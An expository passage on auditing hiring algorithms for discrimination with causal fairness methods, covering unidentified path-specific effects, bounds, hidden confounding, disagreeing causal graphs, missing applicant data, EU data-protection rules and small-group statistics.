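The regression attributes the whole penalty to skill. It compares women and men with equal skill, as we did with Dana and Mark. A woman in such a pair is further above the average for her gender than the man is for his, so she tends to have more of the hidden cause. This adds 0.3 points to her score on average and hides the penalty. With $\lambda=0.5$, the regression would show an advantage of 0.2 points for women.

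The total effect is correct because the two errors cancel: $(c-\lambda a)+a(b+\lambda)=c+ab$. This affects ranking by counterfactual scores. Suppose men average 5 points of skill, and Finn and Eva both have a skill of 5. Finn scores 5, but Eva scores 4.9 because she loses 0.3 points for being a woman and gains 0.2 from her error term.

If skill is a resolving variable, the employer should give Eva back 0.3 points, which raises her score to 5.2 and puts her ahead of Finn. But the estimated direct effect is zero, so the method changes nothing and Finn stays first. If skill is not resolving, the method adds the total effect of 1.3, and Eva gets 6.2, exactly what she would have scored as a man. The method needs a stronger assumption when skill is treated as resolving, even though the correction is smaller.

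The total effect loses this protection when the attribute has causes of its own, as a criminal conviction does.

### A variable on both kinds of path

Path-specific effects can be undetermined even when no causes are hidden. Suppose 20% of applicants would take a career break if they were men and 60% if they were women. Of people without a break, 90% have long experience, compared with 50% of people with one. The software invites applicants who have long experience and no gap on their CV, so it invites 72% of men and 36% of women. The employer accepts experience as a legitimate basis for the decision, but not a penalty for the gap itself.

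To find how much of the 36-point difference comes through experience, we would give men the experience they would have had as women but keep the gap they would have had as men. The same career break would then need a woman's value on the path through experience and a man's value on the path through the gap. Researchers call such a variable a recanting witness. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* states, following work by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, that observational data determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness.

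The difficulty is that nobody knows which people would take a break in both cases. Two populations illustrate this.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a break either way | 20% | 0% |
| Only as a woman | 40% | 60% |
| Only as a man | 0% | 20% |
| Neither way | 40% | 20% |
| Invited in the mixed case | 56% | 48% |
| Loss through experience | 16 points | 24 points |
| Loss through the gap on the CV | 20 points | 12 points |

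Both populations produce the same applicant records. They would also produce the same results if an experimenter assigned gender at random, since each person would still be observed under only one gender.

The problem disappears if the score adds points for experience and deducts points for a gap. The average effect through experience then depends only on how much experience men and women have, not on who would take a break in both cases. But if the employer invites everyone above a cut-off, the two inputs interact again, so the effect on scores can be identified even when the effect on the shortlist cannot.

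An employer with access to the software can at least measure how much the gap lowers women's invitation rate. If it deleted the gap from every woman's CV and left her experience alone, the software would invite 66% of women instead of 36%. This 30-point difference doesn't measure how much women lose because they take more breaks than men would.

### Bounds instead of estimates

Counterfactual fairness needs similar information about the same person in two worlds. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, assume a complete graph with no hidden causes. They prove that even then, an applicant's counterfactual chance of a favourable decision is unidentified whenever the features we condition on include one that gender affects and that affects the prediction. Experience is such a feature, and the data don't show how much experience a woman with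 seven years would have had as a man. Dana's nine years came from the assumption that her error term adds to the average.

Without that assumption, the data still set limits. When experience $M$ is the only mediator, a woman's chance of an interview as a man must lie between the lowest and highest interview rates among men:

$$\min_m P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,m)\;\le\;P(\hat Y_0=1\mid A=1,m_i)\;\le\;\max_m P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,m).$$

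If those rates range from 10% for the least experienced men to 80% for the most experienced, her chance as a man would be between 10% and 80%.

Wu and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated data with four groups of people and a fairness threshold of 0.05. For three groups, even the lower bound on the effect of changing the protected attribute exceeded the threshold, so the data established discrimination. For the fourth, the bounds were −0.082 and 0.147, so the data could not show whether there was discrimination. The simulation also included a predictor built on additive error terms, although the simulated relationships were not additive. In one group, changing the protected attribute would have raised this predictor's rate of favourable decisions from 0 to 100%.

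They then adjusted classifiers so that the upper bound stayed below the threshold. On the Adult census data, this reduced the accuracy of one classifier from 77.2% to 69.5%. Using only features that gender does not affect reduced it to 66.9%.

*PC-Fairness* gives a more general method. In the career-break example, the four groups in the table above are the four possible ways a person's breaks can depend on gender. The method treats the shares of such groups as unknowns and finds the smallest and largest effects consistent with the observed data. Because this is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem, software can find the exact limits. In the example, it would return a loss through experience of 16 to 24 points.

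The linear programme's bounds were often narrow in simulations without hidden causes. For one path-specific effect whose true value was 0.179, it gave bounds of 0.177 and 0.184, while an earlier method gave −0.261 and 0.266. On the Adult data, with a threshold of 0.1, the linear programme classified four of eight groups as unfairly treated and one as fairly treated. It left three undecided, compared with four for the method of Wu and colleagues.

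With a hidden cause, however, the method added no information. The paper reports limits for four groups, such as −0.455 and 0.545, and describes them as validation because they contain the true values. In every group the limits are exactly 1 apart. They can be calculated without a causal graph, since the actual rate is known and the counterfactual rate must lie between 0 and 1.

The number of types also grows very quickly. A score with five grades that depends on gender, three levels of education and two levels of experience has $5^{12}$ types, about 244 million. *PC-Fairness* suggests modelling types only for the variables that cause the problem. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) offers another algorithm that can bound any counterfactual fairness measure, but it is also for categorical data. Continuous scores, which rankings often use, would first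 have to be sorted into a few grades.

### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

When bounds are too wide, an auditor can limit the strength of the hidden cause and see what follows. The regression formula above already allows a simple version. If $\hat c$ is the estimated direct effect, the true one is $c=\hat c+\lambda a$. In the opening example, the estimated deduction for women was four points and the experience gap was two years, so

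$$c=-4-2\lambda .$$

The true deduction would be zero only if $\lambda=-2$, meaning that each extra year of experience was associated with two points less from all unrecorded factors combined. Someone who knows the labour market can judge whether that is plausible. If $\lambda$ were positive, the true deduction would be larger than four points.

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) ask how unfair a predictor could be if its designer wrongly assumed that there was no hidden cause.

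1. Fit a causal model with independent error terms, and train a predictor that uses only those error terms. If the model is right, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
2. Fit a second model in which the error terms have a chosen correlation $p$.
3. Use the second model to compute each person's features as a member of the other group.
4. Give these features to the predictor and record the squared change in its prediction.

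Repeating this for different values of $p$ shows how the guarantee weakens. With more than two features, the software searches for the most harmful set of correlations within a given limit.

They tested the method on US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test, with race as the protected attribute. Unfairness jumped as soon as $p$ moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first jump and numerical instability caused the last rise. At every value of $p$, the method was less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one with access to race and one without. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness as the distance from the supposedly fair predictor's output, not as how much a prediction changes when a person's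 race changes.

The method would also miss the problem with Eva and Finn, where the predictor's unfairness would be zero for every $p$ because linear equations leave the total effect unchanged. In the law-school data, the unfairness must come from nonlinear or interaction terms (the researchers fitted polynomials) or from details of the fitting. An employer who treats skill as a resolving variable would need the extension to path-specific effects, which the paper only outlines.

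*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) bounds the direct, indirect and spurious effects separately. A number $\Gamma\ge1$ limits how strong the hidden cause can be, where 1 means that there is none. Suppose half of the applicants are women and $\Gamma=2$. If an experimenter had assigned gender, the share of women with a given level of experience could then be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.5 times the observed share. The method finds the largest and smallest effects within such limits, and can train a predictor to keep the worst-case effects small.

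The next table gives the bounds in one of their simulations, averaged over five runs.

| Predictor | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Fair if there is no hidden cause | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Trained against the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Training against the worst case brought the direct effect close to zero, but the second predictor's direct effect varied between runs by about as much as it differed from the first predictor's. The bounds contain the true effects only if $\Gamma$ is large enough, and the data cannot show how large it should be.

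Schröder and colleagues consider three kinds of hidden cause, each of which affects the protected attribute and something else, such as a mediator or the outcome. It is easy to imagine such a cause for a conviction or a disability, but hard for gender. In the skill example, the hidden cause affects skill and score but not gender, so the correlated error terms of Kilbertus and colleagues are the more realistic model for gender.

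### Satisfying several models at once

Experts may disagree about the causal graph or its equations. Suppose two experts agree that women in an applicant pool have two years less experience than men. The first attributes both years to gender, while the second attributes one year to gender and the other to how the employer recruited. A score that gives $w$ points per year of experience and a bonus of $k$ points to women is counterfactually fair according to the first expert if $k=2w$, and according to the second if $k=w$. To satisfy both, the employer would have to set $w=0$ and ignore experience.

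Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, describe this as a general problem. As the number of candidate models grows, the only predictors that are exactly fair in all of them give everyone the same prediction, and sometimes two models are enough. They therefore allow a tolerance. A predictor $f$ passes if a change of group alters its output by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ in every model. During training, they add a penalty for exceeding the tolerance:

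$$\text{error}+\lambda\sum_{j}\text{average of }\max\{0,\;|f(x_{j,a},a)-f(x_{j,a'},a')|-\varepsilon\},$$

where $x_{j,a'}$ is what model $j$ implies the person's features would have been in group $a'$, and $\lambda$ is now the weight of the penalty. In the example with two experts, a tolerance of one point would let the employer give two points per year of experience, with a bonus of three points for women. The original software gave five points per year.

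Russell and colleagues tested the method on data from more than 20,000 law students, using two models. One gave each grade its own error term, and the other explained all the grades with a hidden variable for knowledge. Prediction error rose as they reduced $\varepsilon$. On data about reoffending, the method remained clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, even under strict settings.

"When Worlds Collide" (Russell et al., 2017) rejects the simpler approach of averaging the fair predictors from different causal models, because the average could be unfair in every one of them. Its method still depends on a list of models that somebody has to write down. If all the models omit the same hidden cause, their agreement is weak evidence that a predictor is fair.

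Another option is to merge the experts' graphs before training any model, but majority voting can produce a loop, which a causal graph may not contain. Suppose one expert thinks that education affects experience and experience affects skill. A second thinks that experience affects skill and skill affects education, and a third that skill affects education and education affects experience. Each arrow wins two votes out of three, and together they form a loop. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, cite a theorem that no voting rule can always avoid loops without favouring some arrows or adopting one expert's graph.

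One of the two algorithms first removes every variable that even one expert believes the protected attribute affects, then combines the rest. The paper acknowledges that this cautious approach may leave no arrows in the causal graph, and an employer might then have nothing with which to rank applicants.

### Learned graphs that disagree

Wu and colleagues' 2018 ranking method learns the causal graph with the PC algorithm instead of asking experts for it. Other algorithms might have produced a different graph. GES adds and removes arrows to improve a measure of fit, while FCI allows for hidden common causes and leaves arrows undirected where it cannot determine their direction. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) compared such algorithms on simulated and standard fairness datasets. It found that different algorithms can produce different graphs from the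 same data, and that even slight differences can change the conclusion about discrimination.

Reversing one arrow in a causal graph can change how much discrimination an audit finds. Suppose race affects both postcode and education, postcode and education are also causally linked, and only education affects the score, at three points per year. One group averages two years less education, so it scores six points lower on average. If postcode affects education and accounts for one of those years, three of the six points pass through postcode, which is a proxy for race. If education affects postcode instead, all six points pass through education alone. Both graphs can fit the same data perfectly, but an auditor who forbids every path through a proxy would report three points of discrimination with the first graph and none with the second.

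*Causal Humility* (2026) applied the causal discovery algorithms PC, FCI and GES to the Adult data and got graphs that differed substantially in the number and direction of their arrows and in the paths from race, sex, age and marital status to salary. FCI left many of these connections unresolved. The paper therefore recommends distinguishing between paths that are visible, absent and unresolved in a learned graph. Saying that an algorithm found no path from race to salary is a much weaker claim than saying that race has no influence on salary.

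Simulations can measure how much unfairness results from using a wrong graph, because the true graph is known. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) used GES to learn graphs with ten variables and twenty arrows. A predictor given every feature had an average unfairness of 0.264. Restricting it to features that the protected attribute does not affect would reduce this to zero if the graph were right. With the learned graphs, the restriction reduced unfairness only to 0.079, and the result varied greatly across simulated graphs.

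No algorithm for discovering causal graphs is reliably best. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tested three, including PC and GES, on how well their graphs could generate realistic data, and found that the results depended on the dataset. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) uses an expert-drawn graph as its benchmark for heart failure data, but there seems to be no comparable benchmark for hiring.

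*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) questions whether learning the causal graph from observational data alone is realistic and suggests that adding expert knowledge would give better results. Wu, Zhang and Wu did this in 2019 for the Adult data by constraining the PC algorithm so that sex and age come before education, marital status and type of employer, and income comes last. This ordering rules out many wrong causal directions but does not reveal hidden causes.

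In the example with Eva and Finn, gender and score are statistically independent among people with equal skill, because the hidden cause exactly offsets the penalty. PC, GES and FCI all treat that independence as evidence that there is no arrow from gender to score, so they would leave the arrow out no matter how many applicants were in the data. An audit based on their graphs would find no direct discrimination.

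## What applicant records leave out

The previous section assumed that an auditor had a file on every relevant person and that only a cause or an arrow was missing. Recruitment files also leave out some people and outcomes, and sometimes the protected attribute.

### One employer, from advertisement to appraisal

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies files from January 2016 to April 2019 at a large US company that hires consultants, financial analysts and data scientists.

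| Stage | People in the files | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advertisement | none, unless they applied | nothing |
| Applied | 88,666 | education, work history, self-reported race and gender |
| Had an interview | 4,892 | whether it wants to make an offer |
| Received an offer | about 1,000 | whether they accept |
| Joined | about 500 | how they work |
| Have a rating or promotion record | a small subset of those who joined | what their managers thought of them |

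Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants but under 5% of those hired. Fewer than 30 of them joined, so any estimate of how well they did in the job depends on very few people.

### People who never applied

Pay, hours and the wording of an advertisement affect who applies, but researchers often lack even this information. Iommi and colleagues learned from interviews with human-resources staff that a vacancy's budget helps determine the contract type and the experience required, but the job offers they then worked with did not include contract type, salary or target age.

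Suppose skill in a trade is evenly distributed from 0 to 10 among both men and women. Every man applies, but women apply only if their skill is above 4, perhaps because the advertisement lists more requirements than the job needs. Male applicants then average 5 and female applicants 7. Gender has no effect on skill here, and the gap exists only because the pool leaves out the less skilled women, who didn't apply. The earlier rule therefore fails on these records. Nothing causes gender, so the rule implies that the gap equals the total effect of gender on skill, which is actually zero.

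This affects ranking by counterfactual scores most. If skill is not a resolving variable, CIF-Rank would treat the two points as an effect of gender and remove them. A woman with a skill of 7 would then tie with a man whose skill is 5, so the women who applied would lose points because other women had been too cautious to apply. An audit that reruns the software on the same applications with a different name would be unaffected. To fill the gap, an employer needs to know who saw the advertisement and didn't apply. The employer could also vary the wording at random and see how the pool changes.

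### Comparing men and women on a shortlist

Later stages cause a similar problem. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply, and half of each group are strong candidates. A recruiter shortlists all the strong candidates and half of the weak men, but none of the weak women. A manager then hires 60% of the strong men and 30% of the shortlisted weak men. The last two columns show the results if the manager hires 50% of the strong women, or 60%, the same rate as for strong men.

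| | Men | Women, if the manager penalises them | Women, if the manager treats everyone alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied (strong + weak) | 200 + 200 | 200 + 200 | 200 + 200 |
| Shortlisted (strong + weak) | 200 + 100 | 200 + 0 | 200 + 0 |
| Hired | 150 | 100 | 120 |
| Share of the shortlisted | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Share of the applicants | 37.5% | 25% | 30% |

The recruiter sets a higher bar for women, so the shortlisted women are stronger than the shortlisted men. If the files don't record applicants' strength, comparing the two groups hides the manager's penalty in one case and suggests a preference for women that doesn't exist in the other.

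Some researchers have concluded that records of people who passed a discriminatory first stage can reveal little about discrimination at the next one. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, disagree. Their example is a police officer who makes an arrest and a prosecutor who then decides whether to bring charges. In hiring, the recruiter and the manager would take these roles. What matters is that the manager perceives the applicant's gender separately, after the recruiter has finished. Let $Y(a)$ be the manager's decision if the applicant appears to have gender $a$, and let $L=1$ mean that the applicant is on the shortlist. The effect of the manager's perception is

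$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid L=1].$$

Two conditions make it possible to estimate this from shortlisted people alone. With $A$ for the gender that the manager perceives and $X$ for the recorded features,

$$Y(a)\perp A\mid X,\,L=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0<P(A=1\mid X,\,L=1)<1 .$$

The first requires $X$ to include everything else that affected the manager's decisions and differed between men and women. The second is again overlap, which here requires both men and women at every value of $X$. If the files recorded strength, comparing strong women with strong men would give the right answer in both cases in the table. The files still wouldn't show how the manager treats weak women, because none reached the shortlist.

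Gaebler and colleagues checked this on simulated arrests, with 10,000 datasets for each of 25 combinations of officer and prosecutor bias. When the analysis included everything the prosecutor had read, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time, however biased the arrests were. When the analysis left out the officer's report, the intervals contained the true effect only 1% to 30% of the time, and the estimates were too low.

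This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be learned, but employers will find the first condition hard to meet. A manager also reacts to the interview, which may be recorded only in a few notes. If the same person or model draws up the shortlist and makes the final choice, it is hard even to imagine changing the perceived gender between the two stages. The method also leaves out the recruiter's share of the harm. In the example, women still have a 30% chance of a job with a neutral manager, compared with 37.5% for men.

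Data on shortlisted applicants alone distort estimates of a direct effect at a later hiring stage more than they distort other estimates. Employers could prevent much of this distortion by keeping rejected applicants' files and recording what each decision-maker saw.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Some criteria depend on how people would have done if selected. Counterfactual equalised odds, for instance, requires equal selection rates across groups among those who would succeed. The company that Li and colleagues studied rejected 95% of applicants at the first screening and never learned how those applicants would have done.

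The researchers wanted to know whether software would choose better interviewees than the recruiters did, where a good interviewee is someone who ends up with a job at the company. They tested two models. One ranks applicants by their predicted chance of success. The other adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$s(x)=\hat P(\text{hired if interviewed}\mid x)+1.96\,B(x).$$

The bonus $B(x)$ is larger for people whose characteristics are unusual in the training data, because interviewing them teaches the company more.

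They dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways, each with its own assumption. The simplest was to look only at applicants who got an interview. The company hired 17% of those placed in the top half only by the predictive model, and 7% of those placed there only by a model of the recruiters' past choices. But this comparison leaves out the other 95% of applicants, whom the recruiters may have been right to reject.

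To estimate hiring rates for the full pool, the researchers weighted each interviewee by one divided by the estimated chance that recruiters would interview someone with the same recorded features. Suppose a model wants to interview 50 theatre graduates, of whom recruiters interviewed only five. Each of the five stands for ten people, so if the company hired two of them, the estimate is 20 hires out of 50. The researchers estimated that the company would hire 32% of the predictive model's choices and 27% of the exploring model's, compared with 10% of the people its recruiters interviewed. These estimates are too high if recruiters picked the best five for reasons that the files don't record.

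The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check whether recruiters spotted quality that the files omit. Some recruiters passed many more people than others. If they could spot such quality, the stricter recruiters should have chosen better interviewees, but they did not. This result supports the weighting fairly strongly. It supports a fairness audit less strongly, because a higher standard for one group might not show up in an average over all applicants.

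Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the recruiters interviewed, 4.2% of those the predictive model chose and 24.3% of those the exploring model chose.

Interviewing some applicants whom the software is unsure about, or a few at random, is also the most direct way to collect missing outcomes. But it can conflict with a causal criterion. The exploring model used race as an input, so an applicant could get a larger bonus because their group was rare, which is a direct effect of race. A version without race, ethnicity or gender still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had.

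### When the measure of merit is biased

An observed outcome may still be a poor measure of merit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' discretion can bias both hiring decisions and performance reviews, so they claim only that software could improve hiring by the company's own standards. Being hired also depends on whether the applicant accepts, so they repeated much of the analysis using offers instead of hires.

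Applicant records don't show how people who were never interviewed would have done, and two common shortcuts make the resulting bias worse. One is to train software to predict recruiters' choices, and the other is to count everyone without an interview as unsuitable. Suppose recruiters interview half of the White applicants and a quarter of the Black applicants, and the company hires 40% of the interviewees in each group. Counting everyone else as unsuitable gives success rates of 20% and 10%. A model trained on these labels would predict that Black applicants are half as likely to succeed, even though the company hired interviewees from both groups at the same rate.

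When managers' ratings are biased, an audit that relies on them can find bias in accurate software and miss it in biased software. Suppose a manager rates every woman four points below her true performance and every man correctly. If a woman and a man are both rated 76, her true performance is 80 and his is 76. Software that scored true performance would give her four points more than him, so an auditor who compared people with equal ratings would conclude that it favoured women. The same auditor would find no bias in software that copied the manager's deduction.

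The same error affects any path-specific test that treats past ratings as a resolving variable, because the test then allows differences caused by the manager's bias. A name-swap audit of the software's scores avoids the problem because it needs no measure of merit. For the other criteria, the best fix is to use an outcome that doesn't depend on a manager who knows the person's gender or race, such as the score on a work sample marked without names.

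### What European law allows

An auditor can apply few of these criteria to real records without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. European law restricts special categories of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Gender and age are not among them, so testing for racial or disability bias is legally harder than testing for gender bias.

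The EU's AI Act classes software for screening job applicants as high-risk. The Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, including employers, and to other AI systems. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, and the same law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

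The permission applies only when the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The organisation must secure the data it processes, restrict their reuse, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The new permission does not require employers to test for bias.

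These conditions suit some criteria better than others. A name-swap audit uses invented applications, so an employer that wants to measure only the direct effect may struggle to show that it needs real applicants' ethnicity. It has a stronger case if it wants to measure effects that pass through real careers. Withholding the data from other parties makes an independent audit difficult, and deleting them makes the result hard to check later. The deletion rule also seems to fit a single repair of the training data better than a method that adjusts each new applicant's score.

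The underlying data-protection law may change as well. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states agreed their position in October 2026, but negotiations are still to come. Even if the law permits asking, Iommi and colleagues note that many applicants may not want to disclose their gender, age or disability.

### Guessing from names and addresses

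An auditor can estimate attributes that applicants haven't declared. Census tables give the share of people with a certain surname or address who belong to each ethnic group. The auditor can then assign each applicant to the more likely group, or count each one partly in both. Someone with an 80% chance of belonging to a minority would count as 0.8 of a minority applicant and 0.2 of a majority applicant.

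Suppose an employer has equal numbers of applicants from two districts. An ethnic minority makes up 80% of applicants from the first and 20% from the second. In one case, the software invites 20% of minority applicants and 30% of majority applicants, wherever they live. In the other, it ignores ethnicity and invites 20% of applicants from the first district and 30% from the second.

| What the software responds to | True gap | Gap with everyone in their likelier group | Gap with partial counting |
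|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity only | 10 points | 6 points | 3.6 points |
| District only | 6 points | 10 points | 6 points |

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) explain these errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. Assigning people to their likelier group generally exaggerated disparities in their data on mortgage applications, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off. Partial counting tended to understate them. Its error in a group's invitation rate is

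$$-\frac{E[\operatorname{Cov}(A,Y\mid Z)]}{P(A=1)},$$

where $A=1$ means membership of the group, $Y$ is the decision and $Z$ is the name or address. The error is zero when group membership and the decision are unrelated among people with the same $Z$, as in the second row. In the first row it raises the minority's apparent rate from 20% to 23.2%.

A better formula would not solve the problem, because such data generally don't determine the disparity. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) prove this in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* and show how to calculate the exact range of possible values. In the first row of the table, the auditor sees invitation rates of 22% and 28% in the two districts, but the true gap could be anything from 46 points in favour of the majority to 34 points in favour of the minority.

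Guessed attributes do the most harm to criteria that separate a direct effect from an effect through proxies. *PopResume* already reports difficulty finding enough men with women's names. If the auditor guesses the attribute from the name and address, the data will contain no such people, because everyone with the same name and address gets the same guess. The best remedy is to ask a random sample of applicants for their ethnicity and use their answers to measure how wrong the guesses are.

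### Groups that are too small

Even perfect records may contain too few people. Suppose 2,000 people apply, 100 of them (5%) are Black women, and the software shortlists 50. If all groups were shortlisted at the same rate, Black women would get 2.5 places on average. If the software in effect picked the 50 at random, their chances would be as follows.

| Places for the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
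|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 7% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 14% | 7% | 4% |

A shortlist with no members of the group is therefore weak evidence of discrimination. If the software halved each member's odds of selection, the group would get no place about 27% of the time. If the group gets two places, its selection rate is 2%, close to the 2.5% for everyone else, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 7%.

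The scores contain far more information than the shortlist. If they have a standard deviation of 10 points within the group, the standard error of its average is $10/\sqrt{100}=1$ point, so a four-point deduction would be easy to see. It is harder to tell whether Black women lose more than the separate penalties for race and gender would predict, because that compares four averages. If the other three groups have 300, 500 and 1,100 members, the standard error of the interaction term is

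$$10\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{300}+\tfrac{1}{500}+\tfrac{1}{1100}}\approx1.3 \text{ points}.$$

Small groups are a bigger problem for intersectional criteria applied to the top-k than for any other criteria. Merging groups puts more people in each one but can hide the disadvantage the auditor is looking for. Rus and colleagues combined African, Asian and Latin American applicants because some of the groups were too small.

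Data from more vacancies would make unequal treatment easier to detect. Over ten such shortlists, the group would get an average of 25 places under equal treatment and 13 if its odds were halved, a difference of about two and a half standard deviations. The ten vacancies should be for similar jobs, since a penalty in one occupation can cancel a preference in another.
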